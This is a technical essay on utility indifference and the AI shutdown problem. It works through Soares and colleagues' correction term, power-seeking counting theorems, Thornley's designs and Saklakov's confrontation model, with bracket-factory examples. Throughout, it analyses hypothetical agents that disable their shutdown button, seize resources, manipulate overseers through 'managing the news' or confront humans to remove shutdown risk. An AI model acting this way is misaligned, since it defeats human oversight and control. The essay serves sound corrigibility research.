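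Any payoff between 75 and 105 avoids both problems in this example, but the range depends on how many brackets the agent loses by interfering. If the agent lost only 1 thousand brackets by either kind of interference, the payoff would have to be between 95 and 101. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe payoff is 100, the utility available when the button is not pressed. Soares and colleagues propose this value for their simplest version of the model.

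A payoff that makes an agent indifferent can stop doing so when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an indifferent agent that wins the lottery. Suppose c is 100, and the factory program's winnings would let it make 150 thousand brackets. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140, while disabling it is worth 145, so the program disables it. If a fire instead cuts expected production to 50 thousand, leaving the button alone is worth 60, while behaving alarmingly is worth 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 100 = 78, so the program tries to get itself shut down. The designers can't prevent this by choosing c more carefully, because they don't know how the program's prospects will change.

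### The correction term

Soares and colleagues solved this by adding a correction term, f, to shutdown utility. In the unpressed case, U is still equal to U_N. In the pressed case, it is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first expectation is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes a₁ and nobody then presses the button. Adding it compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, which removes the incentive to prevent a press. The second is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a₁ and someone then presses the button. Subtracting it removes the incentive to cause a press.

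The table compares two actions for the factory program. Guarding the button halves the probability of a press but reduces output by 5 thousand brackets. The shutdown utility is 10 in either case.

| | Leave the button alone | Guard the button |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected U_N if not pressed | 100 | 95 |
| Expected U_S if pressed | 10 | 10 |
| Correction term, f | 90 | 85 |
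| Expected utility without f | 82 | 86.5 |
| Expected utility with f | 100 | 95 |

The program guards the button if there is no correction term. Adding the term makes the pressed case worth 10 + 90 = 100 if the program leaves the button alone and 10 + 85 = 95 if it guards the button. These values are the same as in the unpressed case, so the program only loses brackets by guarding the button.

The correction also changes with the program's prospects. After the lottery win, f is 150 − 10 = 140 if the program leaves the button alone, and after the fire it is 50 − 10 = 40. Winning the lottery therefore improves the pressed and unpressed cases by the same amount. The three-step model needs only one correction for each first action, but an agent that acts and observes many times needs one for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations it could have had so far.

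The timing of the comparison matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching the point where it could be shut down if it is compensated only for what it would expect once it had reached that point.

The designers can calculate f without circularity, even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. The value of f varies only with the first action, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best, so after a press the agent chooses whatever maximises U_S. The designers can work out that choice first and then use it to calculate f. The same argument proves Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press will act as a U_S-maximiser, and so will shut down.

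Both f and Armstrong's original shift subtract what the agent expects from shutdown and add what it would otherwise expect, but they compare different sets of worlds. Armstrong compares worlds that are identical up to a random event. Soares and colleagues compare all the futures in which someone presses the button with all those in which nobody does, and these may already differ in other ways, for example because the programmers may be more likely to press the button after a bad year. The agent can therefore gain from bets that involve the button.

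### Why the agent will not pay to affect the button

Theorem 4 states that if one first action has a higher expected normal utility in the unpressed case than another, the agent prefers it. The proof calculates the expected value of U in each case. In the unpressed case, U is just U_N, so

E[U | not pressed; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

In the pressed case, U is U_S + f(a₁). Substituting the definition of f cancels the two U_S terms:

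E[U | pressed; a₁] = E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

The overall expected utility is an average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of the two cases. Since the values are equal, the weights make no difference, and

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

The agent therefore ranks its first actions by this quantity alone, which proves the theorem. The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent won't give up any normal utility, however small the amount, just to make a press more or less likely.

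This rules out the kinds of interference in Theorems 1 and 2, but Soares and colleagues do not regard the shutdown problem as solved. The agent may still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when there is bad news, and by their Theorem 6 it will give up nothing to ensure that its successors obey shutdown commands. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of decision problems that includes opportunities to tamper with rewards. A different construction, in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), meets every requirement except the one about successors, which the paper addresses in an extension.

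### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If the agent then observes that nobody has pressed the button, it also chooses its second action as a U_N-maximiser would.

An ordinary U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button gives the pressed case no weight. It ranks its first actions by E[U_N | not pressed; a₁], the same quantity as in Theorem 4, so it makes the same choices as the indifferent agent. But the ordinary maximiser makes them because it has a false belief about the button, while the indifferent agent can know that the probability of a press is 0.2, or 0.99, and its utility function makes that probability irrelevant to its first action.

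This observation predates the theorem. A reader commented on Armstrong's 2010 post that the modified AI would in effect act as if it were certain of outcome 0, and Armstrong agreed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the version with a button in the same way. One of its conditions for the method to produce an agent that properly obeys shutdown instructions is that both a shutdown instruction and its absence must remain possible whatever the agent does. If the agent could rule out a press, the formula for f would depend on what the agent expects in a case that can't happen. Armstrong's random event was meant to prevent the same kind of failure.

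The same kind of correction also works beyond shutdown. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong used it to switch an agent from any utility function to any other. He proves in Theorem 4.1 that the agent fully pursues the first function until the switch and the second one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. One step of the proof concerns an agent that can act now or wait, knowing that its goal will change in the meantime. It waits if the later gain would be larger by its present goal, even though it will no longer want that gain when the time comes.

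The factory program plans in the same way. Suppose it knows that its owners will almost certainly shut it down tonight. It can spend today making 10,000 extra brackets or installing a machine that would make 20,000 extra next week. The program installs the machine because that is the better choice if nobody presses the button, even though it expects never to use the machine.

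## Which assumptions of the theorems survive indifference?

The indifferent factory program plans as if nobody will press its button, so whether it buys the steel mills depends on what an ordinary U_N-maximiser would do in a world without shutdown. The power-seeking theorems can still apply to that world because the part of their argument about options doesn't need a shutdown state. If their other assumptions hold, they still imply that most goals favour acquiring resources for an indifferent agent, but no longer imply that the agent will avoid shutdown.

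### Combining the two results

No published theorem appears to combine shutdown indifference with the counting argument, so the derivation here is new. The closest informal statement is in Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures*, which suggests solving the shutdown problem with utility indifference and then generalising the solution to other convergent pressures. This implies that indifference to shutdown leaves the other pressures in place. The page lists several of them, including pressures to self-improve and to deceive programmers, but it doesn't mention resources or offer a proof.

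The derivation has five steps:

1. Choose any normal utility function, U_N, and build the indifferent agent's utility function, U, from it, using the correction term for that U_N.
2. By Theorem 5 of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes the first action that maximises E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].
3. Let A be the set of outcomes the agent can bring about without acquiring the resources, given that nobody presses the button. Let B be the set it can bring about after acquiring them. Where chance plays a part, the members of each set are probability distributions over outcomes.
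4. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce these copies leave the full set of options unchanged. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about choices that depend only on expected utility, at least n times as many versions of U_N favour B as favour A, in every orbit.
5. The indifferent agent built from each version makes the same first choice as an ordinary maximiser of that version in a world without shutdown. The same count therefore applies to indifferent agents.

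The theorem in step 4 also requires that the designers allow every swapped goal. This holds because the swap comes before the correction. The designers can put any U_N into the recipe, so they can swap two of its values, recalculate the correction term and get another indifferent agent.

Suppose the program can refuse the mills and keep supplying its existing customers, which is a modest outcome. If it buys the mills, it can't supply those customers, but it can make railway track, build ships or supply every bracket factory in the country. U_N gives these four outcomes the values 40, 30, 20 and 10 in one of 4! = 24 possible orders. The modest outcome has the highest value in 6 of them, and an outcome that needs the mills has the highest value in the other 18.

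The next table compares an ordinary agent with an indifferent one for two of these 24 versions. The probability of a press is 0.2 whether or not the program buys the mills, and the ordinary agent gets nothing if it shuts down.

| Version of U_N | Agent | Refuse the mills | Buy the mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest outcome 40, track 30 | Ordinary | 32 | 24 |
| Modest outcome 40, track 30 | Indifferent | 40 | 30 |
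| Modest outcome 30, track 40 | Ordinary | 24 | 32 |
| Modest outcome 30, track 40 | Indifferent | 30 | 40 |

The correction changes the expected utilities but not which choice is better, so the count is 6 against 18 with or without indifference. If the program could buy the mills and still supply its existing customers, the 6 versions in which refusing was better would become ties, and the count would be 0 against 18.

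Tarsney turns counts like this into probabilities by defining a random agent, whose utility function is as likely as any rearrangement of it. If the designers' U_N were random in this sense and gave the four outcomes different values, the program would buy the mills with probability 3/4. His definition is meant to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, so this probability doesn't describe how real designers choose goals.

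Soares and colleagues' model has only two actions, but the argument extends to longer sequences if there is a correction for every partial history. At the last point where somebody could press the button, the correction makes a press worth the same as continuing. One step earlier, the agent's prospects are therefore the same as if that last press couldn't happen. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If U_N is a sum of rewards for states, the future it plans for is an MDP without a shutdown state, and Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 apply to it whenever their matching conditions hold.

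### Why the count no longer favours survival

The same swaps don't work for shutdown. In the simplified Pac-Man game, let death play the role of shutdown. As in Soares and colleagues' simplest model, its payoff must equal the best outcome available without a press, so if the apple is worth 10 and the cherry 5, death must be worth 10. This goal has three versions:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Better choice | Indifferent to death? |
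|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | Tie | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | Tie | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Survival | No |

Of the three versions, one favours survival, none favours death, and two are ties. But the agent in the version that favours survival would give up almost 5 units of utility to avoid death, which is the kind of agent the designers wanted to avoid building. Turner and Tadepalli's definitions allow for restrictions on goals by counting only the versions inside the permitted set, which here leaves only the two ties. Swapping the apple and the cherry keeps the goal inside the set. Swapping death and the cherry can take it outside, which the second condition of Definition 3.5 forbids.

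Theorem 3.6 is still true for indifferent agents, but it implies very little about their survival. "Most" allows ties, so most permitted goals make survival at least as good as death, and most also make death at least as good as survival. The prediction that agents will avoid shutdown came from the stronger half of Corollary 6.14, under which the second claim is false when there are enough other end states. The proof of that half uses the swap that the designers have ruled out.

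Applying the correction after the swap doesn't restore the prediction either. In the six versions that assigned the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the apple and the cherry, two favoured death and four favoured fruit. If the designers set the value of death to that of the better fruit in each version, all six become ties.

This holds for any action that changes only the probability of a press. An indifferent agent considers two actions equally good if they have the same prospects when the button isn't pressed, whatever they do to the button. A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad presents, leads to the same conclusion. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its button alone, prevent a press or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, he proves that the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers its prospects without one to its prospects after one, and will press the button if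 it has the opposite preference. An indifferent agent has neither preference, and one of the six assumptions is that moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent, so all three actions are equally good to it.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may still interfere with its shutdown button. Tarsney's random agent picks uniformly among equally good options, so if leaving the button alone and the two ways of interfering with it were equally good, it would interfere two times out of three. A small disadvantage to interfering would stop it, but a small benefit would make it interfere. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that an AI might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources. An indifferent agent would then dismantle the button for parts, just as it might acquire any other useful resource.

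*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* similarly says that designers want an agent that turns down chances to spend resources on getting the button pressed or unpressed, but spends resources to get different outcomes within each case. The same distinction applies to the counting argument, where outcomes in the unpressed case can still be swapped with each other but not with shutdown.

### What counts as an outcome

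Turner and colleagues' theorems attach a reward to each state, and an indifferent agent's utility function generally can't take that form. Suppose the factory earns a reward of 10 a day, or 20 a day once it has a working mill, and the discount rate is 0.9. Carrying on forever is worth 100 without the mill and 200 with it, so the program is indifferent only if shutdown is worth 100 before the mill is running and 200 afterwards. A single shutdown state can't have both values because it has only one reward. The designers could use two shutdown states, one for each history, but the rewards of the other states would then determine the rewards for shutdown, so the designers couldn't swap them freely.

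In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout online) examined a version of this problem. An agent is VNM-coherent (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) if its choices maximise the expected value of one utility function over outcomes. In his example, an agent spends ten steps moving between three places, A, B and C, and its reward depends only on where it finishes. Unless it disables the correction mechanism on its first move, people give it a new policy that takes it to A.

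If the reward can distinguish a corrected agent from an uncorrected one, the four possible end states are A after correction and A, B or C without it. Accepting correction is then strictly best for at most a quarter of the versions of any goal. Designers would also like the agent to accept correction towards B or C, in case they change their minds. If the reward depends only on the place, the agent can find all these corrections acceptable only if A, B and C have equal rewards, which leaves it with no reason to prefer any of them. If corrected end states have higher rewards, the agent accepts correction but also has a reason to manipulate people into correcting it when they otherwise wouldn't.

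A commenter suggested giving the agent a compensating reward to make it indifferent to correction. On correction, it would receive the difference between the best it could have achieved under its old reward function and the best it could achieve under the new one. A low reward for disabling the correction mechanism would discourage the agent from doing so. TurnTrout replied that manipulation would still be "weakly optimal", meaning tied for best. Utility indifference guarantees only a tie, which does not meet his definition of strict corrigibility.

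In a comment under the post, the researcher Koen Holtman argued that the example's proof works only if an "outcome" means the final state, rather than everything observable that happened along the way. On his reading, the example shows that designers who want a corrigible agent may have to give it a utility function that evaluates the whole sequence of events. Turner had called a penalty for the disabling action a "hacky prohibition", and Holtman thought the proof showed that such prohibitions might be necessary.

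Another commenter's example supports the point about final states. An agent in a hallway should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If people keep changing the setting, the agent passes the same spot several times in different directions. No utility function over positions alone would produce this behavior.

For utility indifference, Holtman's distinction resolves most of the dispute. Soares and colleagues' U depends on the first action, the observation and the second action, so it is defined over whole histories. The indifferent agent is VNM-coherent over those histories even when no utility function over final states could describe it. The correction term also depends on the probabilities the agent assigns, so the designers would have to recalculate it if they moved the program to another factory. Turner's ranking of end states is fixed and can't change in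 this way.

Losing state-based rewards doesn't undermine the result about resources, because the count swaps values in U_N, not U. U_N can still be a sum of rewards for states. Turner and Tadepalli's version doesn't even require that, since it allows an outcome to be a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item.

The definition of an outcome can't include everything, though. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post noted that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to utility functions over action-observation histories, which record everything the agent does and observes. Suppose the program chooses between two actions at each of three steps, starting with whether to buy the mills, and chance plays no part. Four of the eight possible histories begin with buying and four with refusing, regardless of what the mills make possible. If U_N can give each history any value,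 buying is best for half the versions and refusing is best for the other half. The count favours resources only if U_N doesn't depend on at least some differences in how the agent acted, and gives value to results that the resources make possible.

### Checking the options after ruling out a press

An indifferent agent compares only what might follow from each choice if nobody presses the shutdown button, whereas an ordinary agent compares everything that might follow. For the theorems to apply to the indifferent agent, the options therefore have to match in the case where nobody presses the button, and ruling out a press can change those options.

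Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but if the button is unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm has an expected utility of 10 in the unpressed case.

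The same thing can happen with the mills. Suppose steel prices will rise or fall with equal probability. If the program refuses the mills, it gets one modest outcome when prices rise and another when they fall. If it buys them, it gets one larger outcome when prices rise and another when they fall. Swapping the two modest outcomes with the two larger ones turns each gamble into the other, so the options are symmetric. Of the 24 ways to assign the values 10, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes, 12 give buying the higher expected value and 12 give it to refusing.

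Suppose the owners will press the button if the program has bought the mills and prices fall. If they don't press it, buying is certain to lead to the rising-price outcome, while refusing is still a gamble. Swapping values cannot turn a gamble into a certainty, so the theorem no longer applies. With the same four values, refusing is now better in 14 versions and buying in 8, with 2 ties. With the values 10, 9, 8 and 0, buying is better in 14 and refusing in 8, again with 2 ties, so the orbits no longer all favour the same choice.

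The match is at risk when a press depends on events that also affect the outcome, but a high probability of a press isn't enough by itself. If the owners were 99% likely to press the button after the purchase, whatever happened to prices, both larger outcomes would remain equally likely in the unpressed case and the match would still hold. A press that is certain after one of the choices causes a different problem, because that choice then has no unpressed case for the agent to evaluate.

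### The POWER of an agent that is switched off

In the two-room example, an agent that has shut down has POWER 1/2, while one at the bottom of the right room has POWER 2/3. Compensation removes most of this difference. Suppose the agent is about to enter the bottom state when somebody shuts it down, and that for every goal, the total reward for shutdown equals what the agent would have earned by continuing optimally. Call the state it would have entered s. With the compensation spread evenly over all later steps,

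POWER(shutdown, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V*(s, γ)]

With γ at 0.9, the agent would have earned 6.5 on average by continuing, so the POWER of shutdown rises from 0.5 to 0.65. With γ at 0.99, it rises to 0.665. A gap remains between the POWER of shutdown and that of continuing because POWER leaves out the reward for the current state, while the compensation includes it. One step's reward matters less as γ approaches 1, so the two are equal in the limit.

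The agent still has only one possible future after shutting down, compared with three in the right room. POWER averages how well an optimal agent does, and compensation makes the agent do well by its own goal even though it can no longer act. High POWER here therefore isn't a sign of control over the world. To compare the program's POWER with and without the mills, we should average over versions of U_N in the unpressed case, where rewards still depend on what the program does.

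### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli's results cover many decision procedures that don't find the best option, but they cover fewer when the agent is indifferent to shutdown. The correction term can change which options are good enough after the shutdown button is pressed, even though it doesn't change which one is best.

Suppose that after the shutdown button is pressed, shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 2. Adding a correction term of 90 raises these values to 100 and 92. A maximiser still shuts down, but a satisficer with a threshold of 50 would find both options acceptable and might carry on. The designers calculated the correction on the assumption that the agent would shut down, so it might also no longer make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

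A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's expected utility, avoids part of this problem. Adding the same amount to every option's expected utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent may still sometimes fail to shut down. The five-step derivation holds for maximisers. For any other decision procedure, designers would have to check that the correction works before using the count.

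### Does indifference escape Dreamland?

Thorstad's Dreamland Problem, which replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states, shows how much a count can depend on the way we draw a model. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle into one of three active outcomes, and its goal gives all four different values. Shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 ways to assign those values, or a quarter. If we instead draw shutdown as nine dream states, in which the agent is just as harmless, there are twelve outcomes, and a dream state is best in three quarters of the assignments.

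Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply. But if the number of dream states doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the usual choice to represent shutdown as a single state should matter.

Indifference avoids this objection for the choice between shutting down and continuing. Suppose the program expects a normal utility of 100 if nobody presses the button. If the pressed case contains one shutdown state worth 2, the correction term is 98. If it contains nine dream states, the best of which is worth 7, the correction term is 93. The pressed case is worth 100 either way, so the program has no reason to seek or avoid it. This works only if the dream states belong to the pressed case. If the program could enter Dreamland without a press, the dream states would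 be ordinary outcomes under U_N and would affect the count like any others.

The same objection still applies to the result about resources. In the example with the mills, there was one modest outcome and three that needed the mills. If we distinguish modest outcomes by the colour of the brackets, and there are nine colours, then nine of the twelve outcomes are modest. A modest outcome is now best in three quarters of the versions, so most goals favour refusing the mills. If the program could also choose among nine colours for whatever it made with the mills, there would be 9 modest outcomes and 27 others, and the ratio would again be one to three. Extra detail changes the ratio when it multiplies the outcomes on one side more than on the other.

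Restricting the goals to those for which colour doesn't matter causes the same difficulty as indifference did. Suppose all nine modest outcomes have the value 40 and the three outcomes that need the mills have the values 30, 20 and 10. Any permitted rearrangement must still give the nine modest outcomes equal values, and 40 is the only value that appears nine times, so only the other three values can be rearranged. This leaves six permitted versions, all of which favour refusing the mills. Swapping 40 with 30 in a single colour would make colour matter, which the restriction rules out.

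The obvious solution is to treat the nine colours as one outcome, which restores the count of 6 against 18. This is a sensible way to describe a bracket factory, but it rests on a judgement about which differences matter, not on the theorem. Anyone who applies the combined result to a real agent has to defend a similar judgement about that agent's outcomes.

### The assumptions one by one

The table sets out what happens to each assumption or feature of the theorems when designers build an agent using the correction term.

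| Assumption or feature | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can swap the values of outcomes in the unpressed case | Yes | Each swapped U_N produces another indifferent agent once they recalculate the correction term |
| Designers can swap the value of shutdown with that of another outcome | No | The swap can produce an agent that isn't indifferent, and recalculating the correction restores the tie |
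| The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one | Only if it holds given no press | Ruling out a press can turn a gamble into a certainty, or change its odds |
| Rewards depend only on the current state | For U_N, but generally not for U | The value of shutdown depends on what the agent would otherwise have achieved |
| Different actions can lead to the same outcome | Yes, if it holds for U_N | If every sequence of actions counts as a separate outcome, extra resources add nothing to the count |
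| The agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, as in Theorem 6.13 | Yes, if U_N has this form | The agent plans for a future in which nobody ever presses the button |
| Shutdown has less POWER than continuing | Not as γ approaches 1 | Compensation gives the agent the same long-run reward in both cases |
| The agent need not be a maximiser | Not in general | The correction can change what a satisficer finds acceptable |
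| The count depends on how we divide the world into outcomes | Yes for resources, no for shutdown | The correction makes the pressed and unpressed cases equal however many states each contains, but it leaves the outcomes within the unpressed case as they were |

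## Does indifference to shutdown make taking resources more or less attractive?

The threat of shutdown gives an ordinary agent a reason to take resources, since they can make shutdown less likely, for example by giving the agent its own power supply. But taking them can also alarm the people in charge and make shutdown more likely, which is a reason to leave them alone. An agent built with the correction term has neither reason, so indifference can make taking resources more or less attractive, depending largely on how people would respond.

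### Resources as protection

Suppose the factory program can buy the local power company so that nobody can shut it down by cutting off its electricity. If it carries on as usual, there is a 30% chance that somebody shuts it down, and the year is worth 6 to it if nobody does. Buying the power company removes that risk but uses money that would have gone into production, so the year is worth only 5. An ordinary agent that gets nothing from shutdown values carrying on at 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is less than 5, so it buys the company. The indifferent agent compares 6 with 5, so it carries on as usual.

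For the indifferent agent, the power company loses only the part of its value that came from preventing shutdown. If cheap electricity raised the value of the year to 7, the indifferent agent would still buy the company. It would also still use resources to protect itself against accidents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) makes this point about a different design, in which agents never give up utility to change when they shut down. In its example, a rubbish-collecting robot has to cross a road. If the robot crosses at once, it has a 50% chance of being out of action for the rest of its run and an expected utility of 2. If it waits for the cars to pass, its expected utility is 3, so it waits. An agent with the correction term would do the same, because a collision lowers its normal utility even if nobody presses the button. Fences, spare parts and insurance therefore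 keep their value as protection against everything except shutdown.

### The loss of deterrence

Now suppose the program can act modestly, take resources that its owners don't want it to have, or take them and disable the button. Shutdown is worth 0 to the ordinary agent.

| Plan | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Value to the ordinary agent | Value to the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
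| Act modestly | 6 | 5% | 5.7 | 6 |
| Take resources | 10 | 60% | 4 | 10 |
| Take resources and disable the button | 9 | 0% | 9 | 9 |

The ordinary agent takes the resources and disables the button. If it cannot disable the button, it acts modestly, because the higher risk of shutdown outweighs the gain. The indifferent agent takes the resources and leaves the button alone, since disabling it would lower its payoff by 1 and achieve nothing the agent values.

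The correction term explains why taking resources is worth the full 10. Suppose an orderly shutdown has a shutdown utility of 2. After the modest plan, the correction is 6 − 2 = 4, and after taking resources it is 10 − 2 = 8. A press therefore leaves the program with 6 in one case and 10 in the other. In 60% of cases the owners stop it before it can use what it took, but its utility is as high as if it had used everything. The more it takes, the more the correction pays it for shutting down. (If it disables the button, there is no pressed case to correct, and the plan is simply worth 9.)

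Thornley's own design has a similar weakness, which he illustrates with an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance. Honest work earns $1 and carries a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step. Stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent isn't shut down at that step, it earns another $100. An agent that maximised the expected balance would work honestly, since that yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. Thornley's agent steals, because stealing leaves the user a dollar better off whether shutdown comes early or late. The correction term leads to the same choice, because it compares $102 for stealing with $101 for honest work.

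Thorstad compares agents like Thornley's to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad mainly objects that such an agent performs worse, because it passes up chances to do more good by running for longer. When the agent can take resources, the same reasoning also weakens people's control, because an agent that disregards the risk of shutdown is hard to deter by threatening to shut it down.

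Thornley gives three replies. First, any design short of full alignment will sometimes produce choices that people dislike. Second, the harm is limited if the agent still lets people shut it down. Third, people can then retrain the agent, for instance to dislike illegal actions, so that stealing is no longer the better choice at either length of life. The second and third replies depend on the button still working after the agent has acted. They also work better for the theft of a dollar, which can be repaid, than for acquisitions that are hard to reverse.

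### Which effect is larger

For a single choice, the answer depends on whether taking the resources makes the shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed. In the table, the ordinary agent keeps 95% of the value of acting modestly but only 40% of the value of taking resources. If it couldn't disable the button, it would take the resources only if they were worth more than 14.25, while the indifferent agent takes them if they are worth more than 6. Between those values, indifference leads the agent to take resources it would otherwise leave.

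With the power company, the indifferent agent has the higher threshold instead. It buys the company only if the resulting year is worth more than 6, while the ordinary agent buys it if the year is worth more than 4.2. Compared with an ordinary agent, an indifferent agent finds resources less attractive if people would barely notice them and they make the agent harder to stop, and more attractive if they would provoke people into pressing the button.

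The threat of shutdown also deters an agent only if people can carry it out. An ordinary agent that can easily disable its button takes the resources anyway, as in the table, so making it indifferent changes what it does to the button but not what it acquires. Losing deterrence therefore matters most when people could still have stopped the agent. Indifference also removes the value of resources as protection against shutdown, which matters most for agents that would otherwise have used many resources to make themselves hard to stop.

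A constant risk of shutdown discourages slow investments even when the risk is the same for every plan, and indifference removes that discouragement too. With the discount rate γ at 0.9, the steel mill that tied up the factory's cash for five days was still worth buying, at about 118 against 100 for carrying on. If there is also a 10% chance of shutdown each day, an ordinary agent in effect discounts at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Buying is then worth about 37 and carrying on about 53, so it doesn't buy. The indifferent agent still uses 0.9 and buys the mill.

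### Managing the news

In these examples, whether anyone presses the button is unrelated to how a plan would have turned out. In practice, the two would often be related, because people are more likely to press the button after some results than after others. The indifferent agent ranks plans by what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, so any such pattern changes how good a plan looks to it.

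This happens in the coin toss that Soares and colleagues describe, where building an arm to press the button on tails raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the correction term gives the agent the 10 it would have had from heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and warn that it could lead an agent to take "wild gambles" and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Arbital describes a related fault in a design that gives the unpressed case a fixed weight of 75%. That agent would act as if buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if it lost gave it a 75% chance of winning.

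Acquiring resources is often a gamble too, and the owners can take the role of the arm. Suppose taking resources succeeds half the time, with a value of 16, and fails half the time, with a value of 4. The average is still 10 and the overall chance of a press is still 60%, but the cases in which the owners press vary.

| Owners' behaviour | Chance of a press after success | Chance of a press after failure | Value to the ordinary agent | Value to the indifferent agent |
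|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press regardless of the result | 60% | 60% | 4 | 10 |
| Press mostly after failure | 30% | 90% | 5.8 | 14.5 |
| Press mostly after success | 90% | 30% | 2.2 | 5.5 |

If the owners press the shutdown button mostly after failure, seven out of eight cases in which nobody presses it are successes, so the gamble looks much better to the indifferent agent than it is. That agent values the gamble at 14.5, when the average result is 10. The ordinary agent also finds the gamble more attractive than before, and narrowly prefers it to acting modestly, because it loses little by being shut down after a failure. But it counts only the successes it keeps. If the owners caught every failure and never interfered with a success, the indifferent agent would value the gamble at 16, however rarely it succeeded. Careful supervision of this kind therefore makes gambles that are unlikely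 to succeed more attractive to the indifferent agent.

The opposite pattern is plausible if U_N contains a mistake, because the owners might then object most to what the agent counts as success. In the last row of the table, taking resources is worth 5.5, so the program prefers to act modestly. But if it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it does so, because the whole gamble is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. Soares and colleagues likewise warn that an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it regards as very good news has a reason to change their behaviour. Theorem 4 rules out giving up utility merely to change the probability of a press, but here disabling the button also changes what an unpressed button implies about the result.

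Thornley, whose agents can also manage the news, thinks this is unlikely to cause serious problems in practice. The agent has to commit in advance, because once the coin has landed, it no longer gains by interfering with the button. Building an arm or a robot to interfere with the button also takes resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. This answer is reasonable for coin tosses but weaker for risky acquisitions, where the owners' ordinary reactions may already link button presses to failures. If so, the agent gets the benefit without using resources to build anything.

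Survival can also be evidence about the agent itself. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent treats staying on after resisting shutdown as a sign that it is powerful, and so expects to achieve more in that case. Taking resources without provoking anyone to press the shutdown button might be similar evidence. Thornley expects the effect to fade as the agent forms firmer estimates of its own abilities and of how people behave. He also points out that staying on without resisting shutdown would be good news too, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work.

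Soares and colleagues note that managing the news resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. They suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but leave the details open. According to Thornley, the problem can arise even for an agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what its actions cause, because the agent is conditioning on when it shuts down and not on its own choice. A fix would not restore the lost deterrence. In the example with values of 6, 10 and 9, a button press gives no information about the result, and the indifferent agent still takes the resources.

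### Models in which human override is a cost

Several models from 2026 treat people's ability to stop an agent as a cost to it, which is the assumption that indifference changes. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns a reward of 1 at each step. At every step, people shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. It can instead confront them, which means giving up one step's reward and paying a single cost, C, to remove the risk of shutdown forever. The two policies are worth

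Cooperate: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Confront: γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the agent confronts if C is below 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and p at 0.1, it confronts only if C is below about 3.74. Saklakov concludes that a patient agent will give up a lot to remove even a small risk, unless its goal penalises harming or disempowering people.

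Adding indifference to the model reverses this conclusion. If shutdown is always worth as much as continuing, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Confronting is still worth 99 − C. Whatever the values of γ and p, confronting is worth 1 + C less than cooperating, so the agent won't do it even if C is zero. Saklakov's model has two types of agent: aligned ones that avoid confrontation because of a penalty, and misaligned ones that usually seek it. An indifferent agent has no such penalty but still cooperates.

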